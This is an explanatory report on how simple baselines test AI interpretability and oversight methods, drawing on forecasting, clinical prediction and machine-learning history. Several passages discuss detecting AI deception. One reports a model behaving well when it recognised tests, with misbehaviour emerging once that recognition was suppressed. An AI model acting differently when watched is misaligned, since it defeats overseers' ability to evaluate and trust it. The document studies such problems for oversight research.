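# Simple baselines as a test of AI safety and interpretability methods

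## What a baseline is and what a comparison with one can show

A baseline is a reference method whose score a new method must beat for its own score to count as evidence that it works. AI safety researchers use baselines to check interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside an AI model, and oversight methods, which help people or other AI models supervise one. Both kinds of method can produce output that looks convincing but is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is a position paper named after a study in which standard statistical analysis of brain scans showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper lists many kinds of explanation methods that gave plausible results on networks with random weights, even though those networks had learned nothing to explain.

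Suppose a lie detector labels 1,000 of a chatbot's answers as honest or dishonest and gets 900 (90%) right. If 880 of the answers are honest, a rule that labels every answer honest without reading any of them gets 880 (88%) right.

Very different detectors could produce the 20 extra correct labels. A detector that flags 20 blatant lies and passes everything else labels 900 answers correctly, and so does one that catches 95 of the 120 lies but wrongly flags 75 honest answers. Their accuracy is the same, but the first would be of little use to someone worried about a careful liar.

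A score is evidence for a method only to the extent that simpler explanations would have predicted a lower score. If a detector that notices only a few blatant lies is as likely to score 90% as one with real skill at spotting lies, a score of 90% doesn't help us tell which we have. Luck and memory are also simpler explanations. On 100 answers instead of 1,000, the detector's lead over the rule would be only two answers, which could be luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an AI agent can score well at reproducing a published analysis of a model because it memorised the analysis, and a test that counts matches with the published result will not show whether the agent memorised the analysis or worked it out.

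In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado", which requires no study of the weather, would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

Finley's forecasts still contained information. He gave 100 tornado warnings, of which 28 were correct, and there were 51 tornadoes in all. About two of 100 random warnings would have been correct, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather-research centre. Gilbert proposed a score that subtracts such lucky hits, and on it Finley got 0.216, where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce calculated that the same table of hits and misses would result if an infallible forecaster supplied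 a share of 0.523 of the forecasts and the rest were random guesses. Losing to the baseline therefore showed that the 96.6% was not a valid measure of Finley's success, but it did not show that he knew nothing about tornadoes.

### Naive baselines, weak baselines and ceilings

A *naive baseline* is simple in design: guessing, giving every piece of evidence equal weight, fitting a linear classifier, or just asking the model. A *strong baseline* has had the same tuning, data, access and effort as the method on the other side of the comparison, and a weak one has not. Naive and weak are easy to confuse. A linear classifier that somebody has tuned with care on all the available data is naive and strong. A large neural network left on its default settings, with a tenth of the data, is elaborate and weak, and a victory over it may show only that one side got more work. (Cui and Fan (2026), in *The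 Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, use "baseline" in another sense, for the reference point from which a method measures how much each part of an input contributed.)

A ceiling is the best score available for reference, such as a perfect score or the score of a model trained on the correct answers. The gap between the baseline and the ceiling shows how much a method could have improved on the baseline.

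*Uplift* is a procedure's score with a tool minus its score without the tool. Suppose human reviewers judge the chatbot's answers with 91% accuracy on their own and 93% when they can see the detector's labels. The uplift is two percentage points. The detector alone is less accurate than the reviewers, but it may catch lies that they miss.

Raw differences are hard to compare across tasks. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) gives the reason: a skill that starts lower will climb more points for the same effort. The usual remedy is to divide by the room available:

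normalised gain = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

For the lie detector, with a perfect record as the ceiling, the gain is (90 − 88) / (100 − 88), or about 0.17. The detector has closed about a sixth of the gap between the do-nothing rule and a perfect record. If careful human labellers agree on only 95% of the answers, 95 may be the fairer ceiling, and the gain becomes 2/7, or about 0.29. With the ceiling at 100 and a coin toss as the baseline, which is right half the time, the same detector's gain is 0.8.

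Finley's table gives an even wider spread. His normalised gain is 0.36 against the same number of warnings issued at random, but −0.86 against forecasting "no tornado" every time. A normalised gain is therefore close to meaningless unless the baseline is named.

In oversight research, the best-known measure of improvement over a baseline is the "performance gap recovered", from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). It is the share of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes. The paper's experiments, run at OpenAI, imitated a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels, then trained a much larger model on the small model's imperfect labels for new examples. The baseline was the small model's score, and the ceiling was the large model's score after training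 on correct labels. A large model that did no better than its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels would score 1. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, an early, weak language model, the far larger GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

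A ceiling of this sort is a measured score, so a method can exceed it. In one set of mathematics results in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4%, the ceiling was 19.6%, and the ordinary method reached 16.8%, a normalised gain of 0.66. A refined version reached 21.8%, a gain of 1.27. The gap between baseline and ceiling was 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy changed the gain by 0.12. When the gap is that small, a large normalised gain can depend on a few test questions.

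### The methods under comparison

Most of the methods in this report work on language models, neural networks that read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property of the input or output from these activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A probe trained on the activations behind honest and dishonest answers can be used as a lie detector.

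Unlike a probe, which needs labels and looks only for a property chosen in advance, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, with its own direction and a level of activity on any input. People or other models then guess what a latent stands for from the texts on which it is most active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

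The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but Templeton and her colleagues wrote that they lacked a "gold-standard method" for judging the quality of such a dictionary. The guesses about single latents are also hard to judge. *DECODE* (2026) points out that no true explanation exists to check them against, and that the scores in use can disagree about the same explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked back on a year of SAE research and concluded that they had learned little about what SAEs were good for from better reconstruction of the activations, and far more from tasks on which an SAE could do worse than another method.

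*Steering* changes a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it might work on a medical chatbot that drops sound advice as soon as the patient objects. A researcher records activations on texts where a speaker stands by an assessment and on texts where a speaker gives way to please the listener. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction, which the researcher adds to the chatbot's activations at every token it writes.

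Probes, SAEs and steering are *white-box methods*, which read or edit a model's activations or weights. A *black-box method* uses only the model's inputs and outputs. One of the simplest is to ask the chatbot whether its last answer was true.

To score these methods, researchers need cases with a known answer, which they often create themselves. A *model organism* is a model they deliberately train to have a known behaviour, such as giving wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. A detector should flag Alice's conversations and no others.

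Detectors usually give a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no, and a common measure of how well they do is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. In the invented example, that is the share of all pairs of one lie and one honest answer in which the lie gets the higher score. The rule that calls everything honest gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and it loses the advantage it got from the 880 honest answers. A detector that has merely learned which words liars favour can still get a high AUROC.

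### Three claims that need different baselines

Suppose the hypothetical lie detector is a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.85. Its makers could mean at least three things by saying it works, and each requires a different comparison.

They could mean that the probe's output reflects something the chatbot learned. To test this, they can use a *random baseline*, which is the same procedure with the model, the labels or part of the method replaced by random values. Suppose they train the same probe on a copy of the chatbot with random weights, and it gets 0.60. That is above 0.5 because a random network still passes along some traces of the words that go in. The remaining 0.25 needs some other explanation, and what the chatbot learned is a good candidate. *Dead Salmons* stresses that different randomisations answer different questions, and that a result can pass these tests without establishing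 the claim. A probe's score can show that honesty can be read from the activations, but not whether the chatbot uses that information when it writes.

They could mean instead that the detector is useful for a task. The baseline is then whatever the user would otherwise do with the same time and money, and random weights are irrelevant. If users currently ask the chatbot whether it lied, and that scores 0.80, the probe is an improvement. Google DeepMind's team recommends first trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only if those fail. Steering and probing are themselves white-box methods. Any method can be a baseline if a new one is compared with it, even if it was invented only last year.

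The strongest of the three claims is that access to the model's internals adds something. Testing it requires a black-box baseline developed with the same labelled examples and the same care. If a classifier given only the text of the answers reaches 0.86, the claim about internals fails, at least on this test, but the other two do not. The probe still reads something that the chatbot learned, and it may still be the practical choice, since the chatbot computes its activations anyway and running a second model on every answer costs money. Similar results occur in real research. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading activations gave no clear gain to AI agents that investigate other models.

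A method that passes a test of one claim may still fail a test of another. For example, a tool can help people with a task for reasons unrelated to the model it is supposed to explain, so testing whether it is useful does not replace comparing it with the random baseline.

### Why a false assurance is hard to notice

Finley could check his tornado forecasts against reports from more than 800 stations, and even he thought the reports were incomplete. Nobody has comparable reports of lies told by AI models. A detector that never flags anything gives the same output as a good detector monitoring an honest model. If the model is deceptive, the error may go unnoticed until the deception has caused harm, whereas a false alarm at least gives someone a reason to check again.

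The labels in existing tests are also less reliable than they look. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. One test casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but added descriptions of its upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The answer counts as dishonest in the test, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anybody. If they are right, a detector could do well on such a test by recognising fiction. Model organisms only partly solve this problem. A model that is known to answer Alice wrongly may have only learned a reflex to her name, so detecting its wrong answers is weak evidence that a detector would catch a model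 that plans to mislead.

Methods can also fail without any sign. Barez and colleagues note that a steering direction that has lost its effect raises no error. A search that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception could have missed one in the other 70%.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a direction linked to it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Without that step, the 0% would have looked like success. The 8% should itself be compared with the results of same-sized edits in random directions, since any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

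## Simple rules against expert judgment

After the Second World War, clinical psychologists tried to measure how much an expert's judgment adds to a statistical prediction. They expected a formula to set a minimum that any experienced clinician would exceed when predicting, for example, whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians in all of them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that the expected minimum had turned out to be an upper limit.

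Meehl called a prediction "clinical" when a person weighs the evidence in their head and "statistical" when a fixed rule combines it. A loan officer or a judge can predict either way.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the 136 studies that had accumulated since then. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Meehl's summary, quoted by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, is more favorable to the rules, with clinicians ahead in at most 5% of studies.

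In a large share of the studies, then, the rule and the clinicians were about equally accurate. When they are, the rule is still preferable because it takes almost no effort to use. In several of the studies Meehl reviewed, the clinicians also had the advantage of seeing everything that went into the formula plus other information.

### Models of judges that beat the judges

To fit a formula in the usual way, a researcher needs past cases with known outcomes. Lewis Goldberg of the Oregon Research Institute asked what could be done without them. His answer, in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), was to fit a formula to the expert instead. (Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, had suggested much the same for judges of corn in 1923.)

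Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. The patients had taken a personality test that gives 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these scores and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights.

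Goldberg scored the psychologists and their imitations by how well their judgments correlated with the patients' diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical imitation 0.31. Of the 29 imitations, 25 beat the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the imitations from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologist.

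His paper gives an equation for the difference between the two scores:

model − judge = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings, and G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and ratings that the sums don't predict, so it is above zero if the judge notices real patterns that no weighted sum can express. The first term is the model's gain from applying the judge's weights consistently, which boredom, fatigue and distraction keep the judge from doing. The second is the model's loss from ignoring those patterns.

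For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the formula therefore gains about 0.07 in accuracy by removing inconsistency, and loses about 0.05 by leaving out what the psychologist saw in the profiles that the formula missed.

If this explanation is right, removing the inconsistency in some other way should also remove the model's advantage, and it did. Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, which cancelled out most of the individual lapses. The average scored 0.35, and a model of the average scored 0.33. A simple formula from Goldberg's earlier work on these patients scored 0.44, higher than the best psychologist's 0.39. The formula adds three of the 11 scores and subtracts two others.

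### Random weights and equal weights

Dawes at first believed that a model of a judge works because it captures the judge's expertise and leaves out the errors. He then noticed that nobody had tested this explanation, and that any weighted sum might do as well. He had a research assistant generate 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of several prediction tasks. Only the signs of the weights were fixed in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. These formulas served as a random baseline for the expert's weights.

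Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the full comparison in 1974. The table gives the correlations between the predictions and the true outcomes, as reported in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The last column is for regression weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
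|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the success of those models did not show that they had captured any special knowledge of how to set the weights. Equal weights beat both the judges and their models on every task. The evidence is limited, though, because two of the five rows cover the same 90 students and the admissions committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 people.

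Equal weights did not always beat regression, and did clearly worse on the psychiatric patients, where regression could learn its weights from 861 cases. Much of that gap came from using all 11 scores. Goldberg's formula, which uses only five of the scores and weights them equally apart from sign, gets 0.44, close to the 0.46 of regression. Goldberg derived the formula partly from the same patients, which may inflate its result. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that a forecaster needs to pick the right variables "and then know how to add".

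### Why equal weights lose so little

Suppose two test scores predict how well people do a job. Both are standardised, meaning rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.5 with each other. The best prediction is 0.4 times the first score plus 0.2 times the second. Somebody who doesn't know these weights just adds the two scores.

The covariance of the best composite with the plain sum is (0.4 + 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.9. The variance of the best composite is 0.4² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28, and that of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. The correlation between them is therefore 0.9 / √(0.28 × 3), or 0.98. They rank people almost identically, even though the best composite weights one predictor twice as heavily as the other. The best composite correlates with job performance at 0.53 and the plain sum at 0.52.

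Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a term he borrowed from two other researchers, meaning that accuracy hardly changes as the weights move near their best values. Giving a weight the wrong sign lowers accuracy much more. Subtracting the second score from the first, instead of adding it, gives a correlation with job performance of only 0.10.

The best weights are also unknown in practice. Regression estimates them from a sample, so it fits some of the sample's noise. In the example, the plain sum explains 27% of the variance in performance and the best composite explains 28%, so fitting separate weights can add at most one percentage point. Estimating one more weight from n people reduces the share of variance explained in new people by about 0.72/n on average, where 0.72 is the share that the scores cannot explain. This loss is larger than the gain unless n is above about 70. Dawes gives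 a rule of thumb that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones, and many studies in psychology had fewer.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, generalised the argument. For uncorrelated, standardised predictors, replacing an optimal weight β with a weight a reduces the share of variance explained by (β − a)². If the optimal weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75 and every predictor gets 0.5, the average loss is 1/48 per predictor, or about two percentage points. (Wainer prints 1/96 because his integral omits the density of the uniform distribution.) He adds that a few outliers in the sample can pull regression weights far from their true values but cannot affect equal weights.

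Equal weights do badly when one predictor deserves nearly all the weight, or when the variables interact, so that a high score is a good sign in some people and a bad one in others. Hogarth and Karelaia derived the conditions under which a single variable, equal weights or regression predicts best. The best method depends largely on how unequal the predictors are and how strongly they correlate with one another, so a researcher who doesn't know these quantities has to try all three methods.

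### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It draws on 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, including how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. (The company behind it says that only six inputs enter the risk score.) In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared it with a rule that uses two facts about a defendant: age and number of previous convictions. The rule was right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%, as Route Fifty reported in *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A version with seven facts scored 66.6%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

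About 48% of these defendants were arrested again within two years, so predicting that none of them would be is correct 52% of the time. COMPAS scores clearly contain information about rearrest, but the comparison shows that two facts from a court file contain about as much.

Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people recruited online to judge 50 defendants each from short descriptions. On average these people were right 62% of the time, and the majority vote of a group of 20 was right 67% of the time. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in a rejoinder that these figures favour COMPAS, because it beat the typical individual and did as well as a crowd of 20. The figures fit both this interpretation and Dressel and Farid's, but matching a crowd does not distinguish COMPAS from the two-fact rule.

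In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of records. On the original data they got nearly the same result, with accuracies of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own simple regression. On the other three sets, people did worse than the tools. In predicting arrest for a violent crime, which happened to 11% of defendants, COMPAS scored 89%. Participants scored 83% when told after each answer whether it was right, and 60% when not told.

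A rule that predicts nobody will reoffend also scores 89%, the same problem as with Finley's tornado forecasts. Lin and colleagues therefore checked how well each method ranked people by risk. In a set where 9% of people returned to prison, they gave participants 15 facts about each person. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with an expected 50% for a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, an established checklist, and 80% when ranked by Lin and colleagues' regression. The regression had the advantage of training on records from the same place, but the simpler statistical method again came out ahead. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is weak evidence of how experienced judges would do, though judges rarely get the immediate feedback that helped the participants most.

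### Forecasting competitions

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series of past business and economic data. Simple methods, such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, did at least as well as the elaborate statistical models that specialists preferred. Some statisticians objected that Makridakis and Hibon had not applied the elaborate models properly. Similar complaints arise in machine learning, but there they are usually about how the simple method was applied.

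Makridakis responded by making the next comparison a competition in which specialists ran their own methods. The results, published in 1982, covered up to 1,001 time series, and the more complex methods were again not reliably more accurate. A round published in 2000, with 3,003 series, led to the same conclusion.

Elaborate methods then began to win. The 2018 round had 100,000 series, and its winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, was almost 10% more accurate than an average of three simple methods. The six entries that used machine learning alone were all less accurate than that average. In the 2020 round, on sales at the retailer Walmart, methods based on machine learning took the top places, and the winner beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%. The data suited these methods because it included tens of thousands of related series, so a model could learn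 from one product what to expect of another. Fitted weights should start to help under those conditions. Even so, only about 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark, and most entrants had built something more complicated than exponential smoothing but less accurate.

### What the experts contribute

Simple rules still depend on experts, because somebody has to know which variables matter and in which direction. The example of the two test scores shows how much a wrong sign can harm the predictions. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula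 "that a smart 8-year-old could solve", but add that discovering the formula takes expertise.

A study of bankruptcy prediction shows the same division of labour. Forty-three loan officers asked for five financial ratios and used them to predict which 30 of 60 firms would fail. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers did slightly worse here, at 72%. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, some of which had extreme values, and most of the models then beat the officers. But one of the ratios the officers had asked for, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly by itself, and only nine officers did better. The 80% is too high an estimate if somebody chose that ratio from the five after seeing which firms failed.

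Experts may also know something decisive that no formula includes. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But experts can also wrongly believe they have found such an exception. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had ever done better. Overriding a formula when it seems obviously wrong helps only if the overrides are right more often than the formula, which a hospital can check by recording both. Dawes recommended that clinicians keep such records of their own predictions.

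Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice and good feedback. Firefighting can meet both requirements, but they argued that picking individual stocks does not. They also argued that a person's confidence in their judgment is a poor guide to whether these requirements are met.

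Intuition that meets both requirements can still be less accurate than a simple rule. When people estimated the values of ellipses, a fixed formula set the values, and people learned the right answer after every trial. They became good at the task, with a correlation of 0.84 between their estimates and the true values, but equal weights gave 0.97, even though the formula was not a weighted sum.

Expertise, complexity and simplicity don't guarantee that a method is accurate. Equal weights beat regression on the students but lost to it on the psychiatric patients, and exponential smoothing beat most of the teams in 2020 but not the best ones. Researchers found out which method was better each time by running the simple rule on the same cases as the other method.

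## How weak baselines inflated progress in machine learning

In Makridakis's competitions, specialists ran their own methods, but in most machine-learning papers the inventors of a new method also run the older methods they compare it with. They know their own method better and want it to win. Since 2009, researchers in several fields have checked such comparisons by collecting published scores or rerunning the experiments. Much of the reported progress disappeared when the older methods were tested fairly.

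### Rivals that nobody tuned

Most methods have settings that a researcher must choose, such as how many similar customers a recommendation system consults. Tuning means trying many values and keeping those that work best on data reserved for tuning. Suppose an old search method scores 0.20 with its default settings and 0.25 after tuning, and a new method scores 0.24 after its inventors tune it. The new method's score is 20% better than the old method's untuned score (0.24/0.20 = 1.20) but 4% worse than its tuned score (0.24/0.25 = 0.96).

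In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Jimmy Lin, who studies search engines at the University of Waterloo, described two recent papers that proposed neural networks for ranking documents. Both tested their networks on Robust04, a collection of about 528,000 documents and 250 queries, for which human judges had marked the relevant documents. Both measured average precision. This is calculated for each query by going down the ranked results and, at each relevant document, taking the share of results up to that point that are relevant. The score is the average of these shares, with a zero for each relevant document the system missed.

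The main older method was BM25, a formula from the 1990s. It scores a document by how often the query's words appear in it, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the document's length. Lin tried 760 combinations of BM25's two settings. He also added RM3, which treats the top results of a first search as relevant, adds some of their words to the query and searches again.

One of the two papers reported 0.238 for BM25 and 0.272 for its best neural model, a gain of 14%. Lin got 0.253 from BM25 alone and 0.299 after adding RM3, so the neural model was 9% worse than a combination available since 2004. The other paper had tuned its simplest baseline well, but its version of RM3 scored 0.287, while Lin's scored 0.297, the same as that paper's best neural model.

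To measure how common the problem was, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) gathered 109 papers with results on Robust04 in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. The two papers above were hand-picked, so they couldn't show this, and the first had run its main experiments on a different collection. In 36 of the 109 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median entry in the 2004 competition that produced the collection. In 65 (60%), even the best result scored below RM3 with default settings. Only six beat the best entry from 2004. Some of the papers were about speed or other goals, so a low score doesn't always mean a failed attempt at accuracy.

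### Low scores copied from paper to paper

Researchers often copy a competing method's score from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves. If the method was run badly for the earlier paper, later papers that copy the score repeat the mistake.

Weak baselines inflated progress in metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same thing close together. A shop can use it to find products that look like a customer's photo. Papers in the late 2010s often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade before. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced some of the low scores for two classic methods to a single 2016 paper. That paper's versions of the methods used only a tiny fraction of the image comparisons available in each training step, and it set a key parameter to 1, although the best value is usually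 around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores.

Musgrave and his colleagues then ran 14 methods on the same network, tuning each for 50 rounds and training it ten times at the best settings. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. On photos of birds, a method from 2006 scored highest, at 68.1%. On the other two datasets, the best newer method on each beat it by a few points after thirteen years of work, scoring 85.5% against 81.8% on cars and 76.2% against 73.1% on household products.

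### Unequal resources

A new method may also win because it uses a better network. One widely cited metric-learning paper from 2017 used a network called ResNet50, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues found that before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on the bird dataset and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. Much of the new method's lead therefore probably came from the network.

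In computational physics, researchers often compared neural networks with conventional programs set to a higher accuracy. Partial differential equations describe, among other things, how the speed and pressure of a fluid change across space and time. Conventional programs solve them approximately on a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Several research teams trained a neural network on the output of a slow and very accurate program, then reported that the network was hundreds or thousands of times faster. But the network was also less accurate, and the conventional program could have run faster too on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, point out that this kind of comparison could make a program on a coarse grid appear orders of magnitude faster than the same program on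 a fine one.

"Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related ..." (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two conditions for a fair comparison between machine learning and a conventional method. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be efficient for the equation in question. Of 76 articles that claimed machine learning beat a conventional method on a fluid-related equation, 60 (79%) broke at least one condition. The articles that met both tended to report smaller speedups.

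McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with a better conventional method. It was at least 100 times faster than the original baseline in nine cases, and it beat the neural network in seven. As specialists in the conventional methods, they judged fairness themselves, but they counted an article as fair whenever they were unsure. The ten cases were mainly simple problems in one or two dimensions, where good conventional methods are easiest to find. The networks may do better on harder problems.

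### Reporting the best of many attempts

Suppose a team tries 20 equally good configurations of a new method. Their scores will still differ by chance, because training starts from random values and the test set is finite. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true level. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the team can report an improvement of about 1.9 points that doesn't exist.

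If the team runs the new method 20 times and an equally good rival only once, the new method will get the top score 20 times in 21, since each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest. Giving the rival five attempts raises its expected best score to 1.16 standard deviations above its true level and cuts the false lead to 0.7 standard deviations. A better remedy is to pick the configuration on one set of data and report its score on another, so that lucky results in the first set don't inflate the reported score.

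According to Musgrave and colleagues, most metric learning papers used no separate data for choosing a configuration. Researchers checked the test score at regular intervals during training and reported the highest. Most papers also gave no margin of error, although the claimed gains were often only a few points.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found the same practice in research on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or articles. They examined 18 papers that proposed neural networks for the task, all from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven, mostly because the others lacked usable code or data. They then added simple methods to each comparison, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, and tuned each simple method for 35 rounds.

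Six of the seven recommendation networks did not consistently beat the simple methods. The seventh beat them by 10% to 20%, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011. The published code for two of the networks used the test data to decide when to stop training. Another network beat the best simple method by 50% on the training and test sets used in its original paper, but popular items were far more common in that test set than a random split would make them. On random splits, the network's top 20 suggestions contained 18.4% of the items that users had chosen, compared with 18.5% for recommending the most popular items to everyone and 29.1% for the best simple method.

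Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods but ran the networks with their published settings. This may have put the networks at a disadvantage, though probably a small one, because their developers had chosen those settings for the same data. An extended version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 networks. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) found that neither of two recent networks was the best method in any case tested, and that the ranking of methods changed with the dataset and the measure. When rankings change like this, a team that chooses its own dataset and measure can often find a combination on which its method wins.

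Researchers also select which results to emphasize or publish after the experiments are over. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles whose abstracts gave the speedup over a weak baseline and left the comparison with a stronger one for later in the article. Only four of the 82 articles that met their criteria reported that the neural network performed worse than the baseline. They take this as one sign that many negative results are never published.

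### Whether small gains add up

A weak baseline would matter less if every change that improved it also improved the best existing system by as much. Search researchers have tested this assumption more thoroughly than anyone else in machine learning.

In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected a decade of published results on standard search tests. The short version of their study, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers from 1998 to 2008. Dozens of them claimed significant improvements, but scores on the main tests showed no upward trend. On one test, the free search engine Terrier scored 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

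They also switched common techniques on and off within a single search engine. On average the gains did add up, but how much one technique helped depended on which others were already on. For example, two techniques may rely on the same clue that a document is relevant, so the second adds little once the first is on.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, repeated the test with newer techniques, including six that make search results more varied, which they applied to the output of 71 search systems. A significant gain on a weak system poorly predicted a gain on a strong one, and the techniques made some strong systems worse. At best, testing on several weak systems instead of one made serious harm to a strong system less likely.

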